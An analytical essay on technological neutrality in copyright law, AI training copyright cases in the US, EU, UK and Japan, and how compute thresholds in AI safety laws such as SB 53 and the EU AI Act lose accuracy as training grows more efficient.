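A word's **penumbra** is the set of cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. Greenberg thinks a neutral law's penumbra widens with age, partly because legislators believe the law doesn't need their attention. He would prefer a park rule that bans skateboards to one that bans vehicles. Linford asks whether a Segway is enough like a skateboard to be covered, and warns that every category on a list has its own penumbra. The Rio case supports Linford, because the dispute there was over how far very specific definitions reached. But Greenberg is right that some specific rules leave little room for doubt, as the floor-area limits for bars and shops did.

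His third problem, **perspective**, fits television best. A judge can look inside a machine or only at what comes out of it. The Second Circuit looked inside Cablevision's system and counted copies, while Breyer looked at what Aereo's subscribers saw on their screens. Greenberg finds the same inconsistency in the file-sharing cases, where services that gave users much the same thing lost on different legal theories because they were built differently. Congress could reduce the problem by stating which view judges should take. Linford objects that a test of whether a new device is "substantively equivalent" to a listed one raises the same question. He suggests judges should at least say which view they take, which neither Breyer nor Scalia did.

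Greenberg calls neutrality a pretense because it judges newcomers by rules that suited the old business, which favours established companies. Linford answers that Congress chose broad protection deliberately and that applying it to everyone is a kind of equality. Aereo's treatment supports both views. The neutral clause applied to cable and Aereo alike, as Linford says, but the two were treated unequally because only cable could use the specific licence.

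Greenberg calls his alternative "technological discrimination". Congress would write rules for known technologies, in terms broad enough to cover close substitutes, and courts and agencies would decide how to treat anything new. Operators of most new technologies outside those categories would pay a compulsory licence fee. Linford doubts that Congress would pass this, and proposes that judges use a power they already have. A judge who found infringement could order the service to pay a continuing royalty instead of shutting it down. The Court of Claims thought in 1973 that it had no such power, but the 1976 act lets judges decide whether to grant an injunction. A royalty would have suited the Aereo case, in which subscribers were watching programmes that broadcasters sent out free.

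### Extending rights or rebalancing them

Craig thinks Greenberg's criticisms apply to only some versions of neutrality. In the narrowest version, judges look at the words of the statute and the technical act, and automatically extend the owner's rights to each new medium, so every technical copy counts as a copy in law. In the second, they treat devices with the same function alike. In the third, which she prefers, they ask what treatment would keep the existing balance between authors and users, even if that means a different rule for a new device.

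Deborah Tussey's *Technology Matters* (2005) offers judges three rules of thumb that rely heavily on the second version. Judges should normally treat functional equivalents alike. If a device has no equivalent, they should apply copyright's core concepts without dwelling on technical details. They should also give more weight to policy and market evidence. Craig replies that reasonable people disagree about which devices are equivalent. Aereo's opponents compared it to cable, and its supporters compared it to a video recorder. Both comparisons were apt, and the choice between them decided the case.

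Canadian judges have tested these ideas more openly than American judges, because the Supreme Court of Canada treats technological neutrality as a principle for interpreting the whole Copyright Act. Its judges still disagree about how to apply the principle. In *Robertson v. Thomson* (2006), a freelance journalist objected to a newspaper putting her articles in an electronic database. All nine judges endorsed neutrality, but four saw the database as equivalent to a shelf of old newspapers, while the other five thought it broke the paper up into separate articles, so the publisher could not rely on its rights in the newspaper as a whole.

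In 2012 the court decided three disputes about music online by asking what neutrality required:

- In *Rogers*, services that streamed songs on request argued that each stream went privately to one customer. The court held that they were communicating with the public, as a broadcaster does. This was close to Aereo's argument, and the Canadian judges rejected it two years earlier without having to compare anyone to a cable company.
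- In *Bell*, the court had to decide whether free previews of songs were fair. It looked at the length of each preview and not at the total number streamed, because a total would make almost any digital use look excessive.
- In *Entertainment Software Association*, it considered video games that customers downloaded, with music in them. The publishers had already paid for the right to copy the music, and a collecting society wanted a second royalty for communicating it. Five judges refused. They called the internet "a technological taxi" that delivers the same copy a shop would sell. Justice Rothstein, dissenting, answered that taxis need not give free rides.

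The first ruling extended the owner's right, while the other two limited what owners could charge for. Craig's third version can explain all three, but a principle that can support such different results does little to help a company predict what a court will decide. She accepts that it does not determine the answers and defends it as a way of asking the right question.

The court set a limit on the principle in *CBC v. SODRAC* (2015). Digital broadcasting requires a station to make extra copies of a programme's music just to get it on air. Rothstein, now writing for the majority, held that these counted as copies and that neutrality "cannot change the express terms" of the act. Neutrality could affect only the size of the royalty, which should reflect how much value the copies added. Justice Abella, in dissent, thought that charging for the copies penalised the new technology for how it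 worked. In 2022 the court returned to downloads and streams and again refused to read the act as requiring an extra royalty for online delivery.

Abraham Drassinower's *Remarks on Technological Neutrality in Copyright Law as a Subject Matter Problem* offers a way to decide such cases without weighing policy. Copyright can treat an engraving and a digital photograph as the same work only because it protects the author's expression and ignores the material that carries it. He argues that copying the material for a purely technical purpose, without using the expression, should therefore not infringe. This test would have allowed the Canadian broadcasters' extra copies and Cablevision's buffers. It would not have helped Aereo, however many antennas the company used, because its subscribers watched the programmes for their content. The test does not settle who performs the work when a customer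 presses the button, the issue that divided Breyer and Scalia. Judges would also have to apply it against the plain wording of a statute, which the majority in *SODRAC* declined to do.

### Who was at the table

In *Digital Copyright* (2001) and earlier work, the American copyright scholar Jessica Litman argues that Congress has long left copyright bills to negotiation among the affected industries. The participants agree on broad rights, and each then secures a narrow exception that fits its current business. An industry that does not yet exist cannot bargain, so it is later subject to the broad rights without an exception of its own.

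The bargain over digital recorders strongly supports her view, because within a few years it did not cover the Rio. The safe harbour for storing users' files is a counterexample. Copyright owners bargained over it with telephone and internet companies, and it still suited YouTube. Negotiators can evidently write lasting terms when their own businesses are changing quickly and they need room to grow.

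The cable licence fits Litman's account most closely. Broadcasters, cable operators and copyright owners had agreed on the outline of a deal in 1971, and Congress built section 111 around the business those parties knew. After satellite companies began relaying television, Congress wrote a separate licence for them in 1988. Internet services have never obtained one. Cable operators still calculate part of their fee from limits on distant stations that federal regulators abolished in the early 1980s.

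## How is copyright law coping with AI training?

Congress gave cable operators a licence, but AI developers have so far had to defend their training practices in court. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, counted 87 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by March 2026.

To train a model, a developer copies books, web pages or pictures into a dataset. A program then uses the dataset to adjust the model's weights, which may end up holding some passages almost word for word. When people later ask the model for text or pictures, the output may resemble somebody's work. The dataset clearly contains copies, so developers need an exception for it. The United States has fair use, the European Union has an exception for *text and data mining* (the automated analysis of large collections of material), and Japan has an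 exception that depends on why somebody uses the work.

### The headnotes

Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes court opinions with *headnotes*, short summaries of each point of law. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search tool that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from opinions. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to a competitor, so Ross bought training data from a contractor, whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write roughly 25,000 questions, each with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed within a year.

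In 2023 Bibas, an appeals judge hearing Thomson Reuters v. Ross in a Delaware trial court, left the question of fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). Ross had never shown its users a headnote, and according to Klehr's *A Delaware federal court rejects an AI company's fair use defense*, a law firm's summary, Ross won on the nature of the works and the amount taken. Bibas gave more weight to Ross's purpose, which was to build a rival to Westlaw, and to the effect on the market. He even counted harm to a potential market in data for training legal AI. Sag (2025) quotes that passage in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a critique of the ruling.

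### Two rulings in one week

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a permanent digital library. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Three authors sued, and Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. He held that training was fair use because the model learned from the books to write something different, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given anyone copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because each scan replaced a printed copy. Building a library from pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

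Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same San Francisco court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, complained that Meta had taken their books from pirate websites to train its Llama models. Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training and ruled for Meta. But he stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments, and he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases.

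The judges disagreed most about the fourth fair use factor, market harm. Authors might lose the fees that developers would otherwise pay for training data. They might also lose sales to the many new books on the same subjects that people produce with the model, a harm lawyers call *market dilution*.

| | Lost fees for training data | Competition from what the AI produces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
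| Bibas, *Ross* | Counted | Counted, because Ross was building a rival product | Not fair use |
| Alsup, *Bartz* | Not counted | Not counted | Training fair, pirated library not |
| Chhabria, *Kadrey* | Not counted | Would count, but the authors had too little evidence | Fair use on this evidence |

Both San Francisco judges shared Judge Jacobs's objection to the lost-fees argument in the Texaco case, that owners have a market to lose only if the law already entitles them to be paid. They disagreed about dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because one person with a model can produce competing books far faster than any teacher can train writers. He expected dilution to hurt little-known authors more than famous ones.

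Nearly two months earlier, Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) had called a ruling based on dilution highly unlikely. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, takes unrestricted donations from Meta and Amazon, but the precedents largely supported its prediction. In the book-scanning cases, the judges had counted only readers who might use the copy instead of the original. Chhabria would also count readers who buy a different book written with the model's help. Fair use let him consider a harm that no earlier copying technology had caused on this scale, and it let two judges of the same court, applying the same words in the same week, reach opposite views on whether that harm matters.

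### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing damages of up to $150,000 for each pirated book, and he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, which is about four times the legal minimum. The settlement covered far fewer works than the seven million files, partly because the collections contained many duplicates and owners had to have registered their copyright in time.

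Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The copyright owners gave up claims only over its past conduct. They gave it no licence for future training, and they can still sue over what Claude writes. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Calling it a benchmark is misleading, because Alsup had held that the training was lawful and Anthropic was paying to settle claims over the pirated copies. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review his ruling on training.

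### The first appeal

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, heard Ross's appeal in June 2026. It was the first federal appeal argued on whether AI training is fair use. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists how Ross differed from the larger defendants: its tool didn't generate text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed directly.

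Ross relied on the same court's April 2026 ruling that a website was probably making fair use when it republished technical standards that lawmakers had written into building codes. The site had copied the standards word for word, but to tell people what the law was. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the owner of those standards had failed to prove market harm, while Thomson Reuters had a stronger case. Ross's lawyer also conceded that "at some level" a user would find the two products the same.

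On 29 September the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, aiming to compete directly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of *merger*, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. The doctrine matters for headnotes because an editor can restate a legal point in only so many ways.

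Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market in training licences exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), writing for an alliance of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, also expects it to trouble the makers of chatbots. But Montgomery-Reeves summed up her reasons as creativity, similar purpose and competition, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court explicitly said this was not a generative AI case. The decision also doesn't bind the judges in San Francisco. It resembles the earlier rulings against the Internet Archive and Texaco, and does less to answer Chhabria's question about novels.

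### Europe's exception for data mining

In 2019 the EU added two exceptions for text and data mining to its closed list. The first lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The second lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible" works for any purpose and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can opt out of the second by reserving the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online.

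When EU legislators wrote the copyright exceptions for text and data mining, they were thinking of uses such as searching medical papers for patterns. But they defined mining as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from digital text and data. This technology-neutral definition could cover generative AI without amendment, but it was less clear that it did, because a chatbot's developer wants a machine that writes, as well as information about writing. Verfassungsblog (2025) described the scope of the exceptions as still in dispute.

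German courts first ruled on the collection of training data. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a dataset of billions of links to online pictures, with descriptions, that developers use to train image generators. In 2021 it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke to check that the description matched. He had sold the picture through an agency whose website forbade automated collection. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. In December 2025 the appeal court agreed, and held that the general exception also covered the copy, because the agency had written its ban in ordinary English and Kneschke had not shown that programs in 2021 could recognise it as a reservation of rights.

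The EU Court of Justice has its own case, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, in which a Hungarian news publisher complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), whose advice does not bind the judges, advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He still gave a provisional view that the general exception normally covers training.

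*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the limits Szpunar placed on this. Developers may not collect from plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect opt-outs, usually made through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Szpunar thought that even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough, if current programs can reliably interpret it.

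A ban that was not machine-readable in 2021 may therefore be machine-readable now. The meaning of "machine-readable" changes with technology without amendment, much as that of the American exemption for home radio equipment did. The drawback is also similar, since owners who write "no AI training" at the foot of a page cannot be sure that this counts as machine-readable until a court has considered what programs could read at the time.

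Most of Szpunar's opinion concerns answers to users. Gemini fetches current web pages to answer questions about the news. In his view, this infringes copyright only if Gemini bypasses a barrier such as a paywall, or repeats an article's wording so closely that nobody needs the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press notice, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures against it. This standard is stricter for companies than the one the US Supreme Court applied in *Cox*, where the record companies had to prove intent.

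Like Company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool the article never mentioned, and that Szpunar doubted the summary infringed. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to such use by leaving articles freely accessible. German judges had accepted a similar argument about thumbnails in 2010.

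### Is the model a copy?

Courts in Munich and London considered within a week of each other whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. If it is, anyone who distributes the model is also distributing those works.

GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced them almost exactly in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, even though people needed a computer to perceive them. In its view, the data-mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare and analyse a dataset, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model. The ruling was open to appeal.

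A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English judge had reached nearly the opposite result. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued over the training of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then relied on an old provision against importing an "infringing copy", which Parliament wrote with objects like pirated books in mind. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the provision can apply to something intangible, such as a file. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because they neither stored nor reproduced Getty's pictures. She later let Getty appeal on this point.

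The GEMA and Getty rulings conflict less than they seem to, because in GEMA the model had reproduced lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claims over Stable Diffusion's output. Still, the judges faced the same question as the US Supreme Court in 1908, whether an object counts as a copy if no person can read the work in it. In the United States, the wording about machines that Congress added in 1976 favours the Munich court's view in GEMA, but only if the weights contain the work, which may be true of a famous song but not of most photographs.

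### Japan's test of purpose

Japan's parliament passed its exception in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, people may use a work as far as they need to if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them. The article includes data analysis as an example. It replaced a narrower exception for analysis by computer, and it does not let copyright owners opt out. Drassinower's proposal that copying for a purely technical purpose should not infringe would lead to a similar rule.

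A general clause excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on the exception and this clause. Under the guidance, a developer who fine-tunes a model to reproduce the expression in particular works intends people to enjoy those works, and so falls outside the exception. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis would cause unreasonable harm. The guidance does not bind judges, who will have to decide how much harm is unreasonable.

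### Speed, clarity and new laws

Legislators who wrote copyright exceptions gave the first answers. Developers in Japan had permission from January 2019, and most of those in the EU had it from 2021. American developers trained on the same kind of material at their own risk, and the first final rulings on fair use came in 2025. But the fair use standard let them start without waiting for Congress. The gap was also smaller in court, where the Hamburg judgment came only five months before Judge Bibas changed his mind about fair use.

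The European exception requires developers to have lawful access to the works they copy, which makes it clearer about pirated books than US law, where two San Francisco judges, Alsup and Chhabria, disagreed about whether downloading from a pirate site was a separate wrong. The exception's rules on opt-outs are less clear, and the Court of Justice has not yet confirmed that it covers generative AI.

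Fair use needed no amendment. The EU needed a new exception in 2019, then had to support it with the AI Act of 2024 because copyright owners could not tell whether developers were respecting their opt-outs. Developers of general-purpose models must now have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a summary of their training data. Britain has struggled the most. Its 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed extending it to any purpose, but later dropped the plan. In December 2024 it proposed an opt-out like the EU's, but after protests from musicians and writers, it reported in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option.

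### What each side wants in 2026

In March 2026 the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material was lawful, but that the courts should decide. It also invited Congress to consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively over licences. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* describes a dispute between the two sides in Ross's appeal over whether a Justice Department statement on AI supported fair use. Australia's government ruled out a data-mining exception in October 2025. Two months later an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for training and a central body to collect the royalties.

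Developers mostly defend the exceptions they have. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy paper funded by Meta, argues that the EU's opt-out is a fair compromise if owners use standard machine-readable signals, and that copyright can still protect them against infringing outputs. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, though the signal won't stop chatbots from fetching articles to answer questions. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that publishers can make much use of an opt-out. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain, which he writes no competition authority has found. A publisher that opts out gets paid only if the developer then makes an offer.

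Many creators want to be asked before AI companies train on their work. In March 2026 nearly 10,000 writers put their names to *Don't Steal This Book*, which contained nothing but the names. Malone and Pasquale propose adding a "learnright" to the six exclusive rights in the US copyright statute, which would require AI companies to license a work before training on it. Clearing houses like ASCAP could collect the fees. The market would set the price, whereas Congress set the fee for piano rolls. Auditors would check which works a company had used, without trying to trace their influence on the model's output. Employees who reported unlicensed training could earn rewards. Only owners who signed up would have the right, so old books with untraceable owners would remain available for training.

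The proposal would let training continue and make developers pay for it, which judges have not been able to do with fair use. Its drafters would still have to define learning. Spam filters and search engines also learn from other people's writing, and so did Ross's tool. A definition that covered all of them would impose fees on products that nobody uses in place of a book. One that named today's language models would give developers a reason to build something slightly different to avoid the fees.

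## How do compute thresholds age?

A learnright law that named today's language models would soon fail to cover newer kinds. Lawmakers who regulate AI for safety faced the same difficulty, and most of them chose a compute threshold. Since 2023 they have attached duties to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Like the floor-area limits for restaurants that play the radio, a compute threshold is clear to anyone who can measure, but it can end up in the wrong place. Developers are learning to train strong models with less compute while using more for their largest ones, so the same threshold can become too high to cover some strong models and too low to single out the largest.

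### Why lawmakers count operations

A safety law has most of its effect before a developer releases a model, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the main argument for counting the operations used in training instead, since training compute roughly predicts what a model will be able to do.

The number is also easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips at full speed for six months. A developer has to arrange that much hardware before training starts and would struggle to hide it, because the data centre's owner can tell how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model. Because compute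 costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler add that developers will find a compute threshold hard to get around. Aereo lost nothing by giving each subscriber a separate antenna, but a developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, which needs less supervision. That is true only while training methods stay the same. Although Heim and Koessler accept that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result, and describe this as gradual progress rather than evasion, the reason a strong model falls below the threshold hardly matters to a regulator.

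### The thresholds and what they count

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Training, with no counting method in the order |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began on 2 August 2025 | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning |
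| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The original training run, plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Training; the bill as first passed also covered some distilled models |

Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common subjects of the three laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

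The American order required developers to tell the government about large training runs and to share the results of safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order was aimed at models that nobody had yet released. Trump revoked the order before any such model came out. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first released model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

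The EU set its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, which some existing models had already passed. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower number, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as the copyright policy. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning uses about 1 percent of pre-training compute in most cases, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew, so very few modifiers would reach a third.

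In September 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold but imposes lighter duties. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU and California laws would give different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^25 to run an older model that writes practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 by the EU's method. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so the developer could leave out the older model's operations and report 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the state's threshold. Either total exceeds the EU's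 lower threshold.

Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count only pre-training compute because the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, fine-tuning added little to the total, and downstream developers would have had to recalculate the total each time they adjusted a model. The lawmakers who counted more than pre-training chose better. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pre-training used to account for 90 to 99 percent of the total, but that developers now also rely on synthetic data, reasoning training and *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one.

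### How quickly the number falls behind

Suppose that a lawmaker picks a threshold because models trained with that much compute have some worrying ability, and that better methods divide the compute needed for that ability by *g* every year. If it takes *C* operations today, it takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement has fallen tenfold when *g*^*t* = 10, which means after

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g* years.

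| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough | Compute that matches a 10^26 model after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold drop each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) put the rate at about sixfold a year. The sixtyfold row is an extreme case, included because AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains.

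The American order was signed a little over three years ago. At the threefold rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from the time of the signing with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and at the sixfold rate with about 4 × 10^23. Both figures are below the EU's and California's thresholds. The rates are averages across many abilities, so the compute needed for one particular dangerous skill may fall faster or slower.

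Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this problem when SB 53 was new, pointing out that the law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. US government testers had found those models far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than similar American ones. The example shows that a widely used model from a leading developer can be well under the threshold. It is weaker evidence that the law misses dangerous models, because a model can be easy to hijack without being able to cause the catastrophes SB 53 is about.

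### More models above the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of models added will grow each year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast for 10^26. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. It counted only *notable* models, such as highly cited or widely used ones.

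| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, a regulator would have to supervise dozens of models. Many of the later ones would be ordinary products for their time, made by companies with much smaller budgets than OpenAI's or Google's. The law would then resemble the 1998 exemption for restaurants, whose clear numerical limits covered most of the industry.

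Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But developers keep their compute figures secret, so a company could not tell whether it was covered without knowing its rivals' figures. A rival's next run could also change whether the company was covered.

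A relative threshold also rises while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for two years, a threshold meant to cover only the largest runs would have to rise sixteenfold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year in those two years, a threshold meant to cover every model with that ability would have to fall to a ninth of its original level. Two thresholds that started at the same number would then be 144 times apart, so a statute with a single number could not serve both purposes.

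Heim and Koessler decline to say which way a threshold should move. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Regulators would have reason to raise it if they learned that the models above it are fairly harmless, or if the duties began to burden small developers. The right threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself, for example on how quickly companies fix the software flaws that a model finds.

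SB 53 contains reasons both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to complete a review by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes that keep the definition on models "at the frontier". This suggests a higher number as training runs grow. But in the findings at the start of the same statute, California (2025) warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The threshold would have to be lower to cover those models.

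### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan published the company's figures for training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed the low compute to rapid progress in algorithms.

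The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that some of the models below 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that some had used much less compute and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures. He added that a 10^26 threshold had left a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

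*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase. Anthropic therefore counted roughly as California requires, and the models are not below the threshold merely because it left out some of the training.

Anthropic said "most" and gave no figures for individual models. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5 had used more than 10^26 operations, while several earlier Opus models had used less. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law requires developers to publish a report only with new models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release the others without one.

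The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is a good measure because outsiders can check it. Public estimates of a leading company's training runs had typically been too high. Data-centre owners could have had more accurate figures, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's law place duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 had also covered companies that supply compute. Epoch AI's forecast also started from estimates for existing models. If those estimates were too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models will cross 10^26 than it projected, and the more pressing problem with California's threshold is that it misses strong models.

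Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described 10^26 operations as a starting point. In June 2026 it proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, but covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The financial test deals with the crowding that Epoch AI forecast, because it would exempt a start-up with a 10^25 model, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The proposal acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall further, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities.

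McCandlish said the lower number might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. He said he thought this was reasonable. Anthropic does have an interest in how the rules treat its rivals, and outsiders cannot check its efficiency claim. But a firm that wanted to escape regulation would have had little reason to publish that its models were below the threshold.

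Lowering the threshold tenfold would solve the problem only briefly. At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^25 set in June 2026 would be as outdated by September 2027 as 10^26 was when Anthropic made the proposal. At the threefold rate, that would take until the middle of 2028.

According to backslashN, the disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If strong models need less compute than people thought, somebody could train one on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the newest methods.

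### Work that the count misses

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 worked answers generated by R1. The one with 14 billion parameters beat QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model more than twice its size. The fine-tuning took very little compute because the smaller models copied methods R1 had already learned.

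A law that counts only the compute used to train the student will badly underestimate a distilled model. Counting the compute the teacher used to write its answers, as the EU does for synthetic data, adds something, but producing an answer takes far less compute than learning how to produce it. The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, whatever the student's own total compute. That works when a company distils its own model, but a company that distils a rival's chatbot may not know how the rival trained it.

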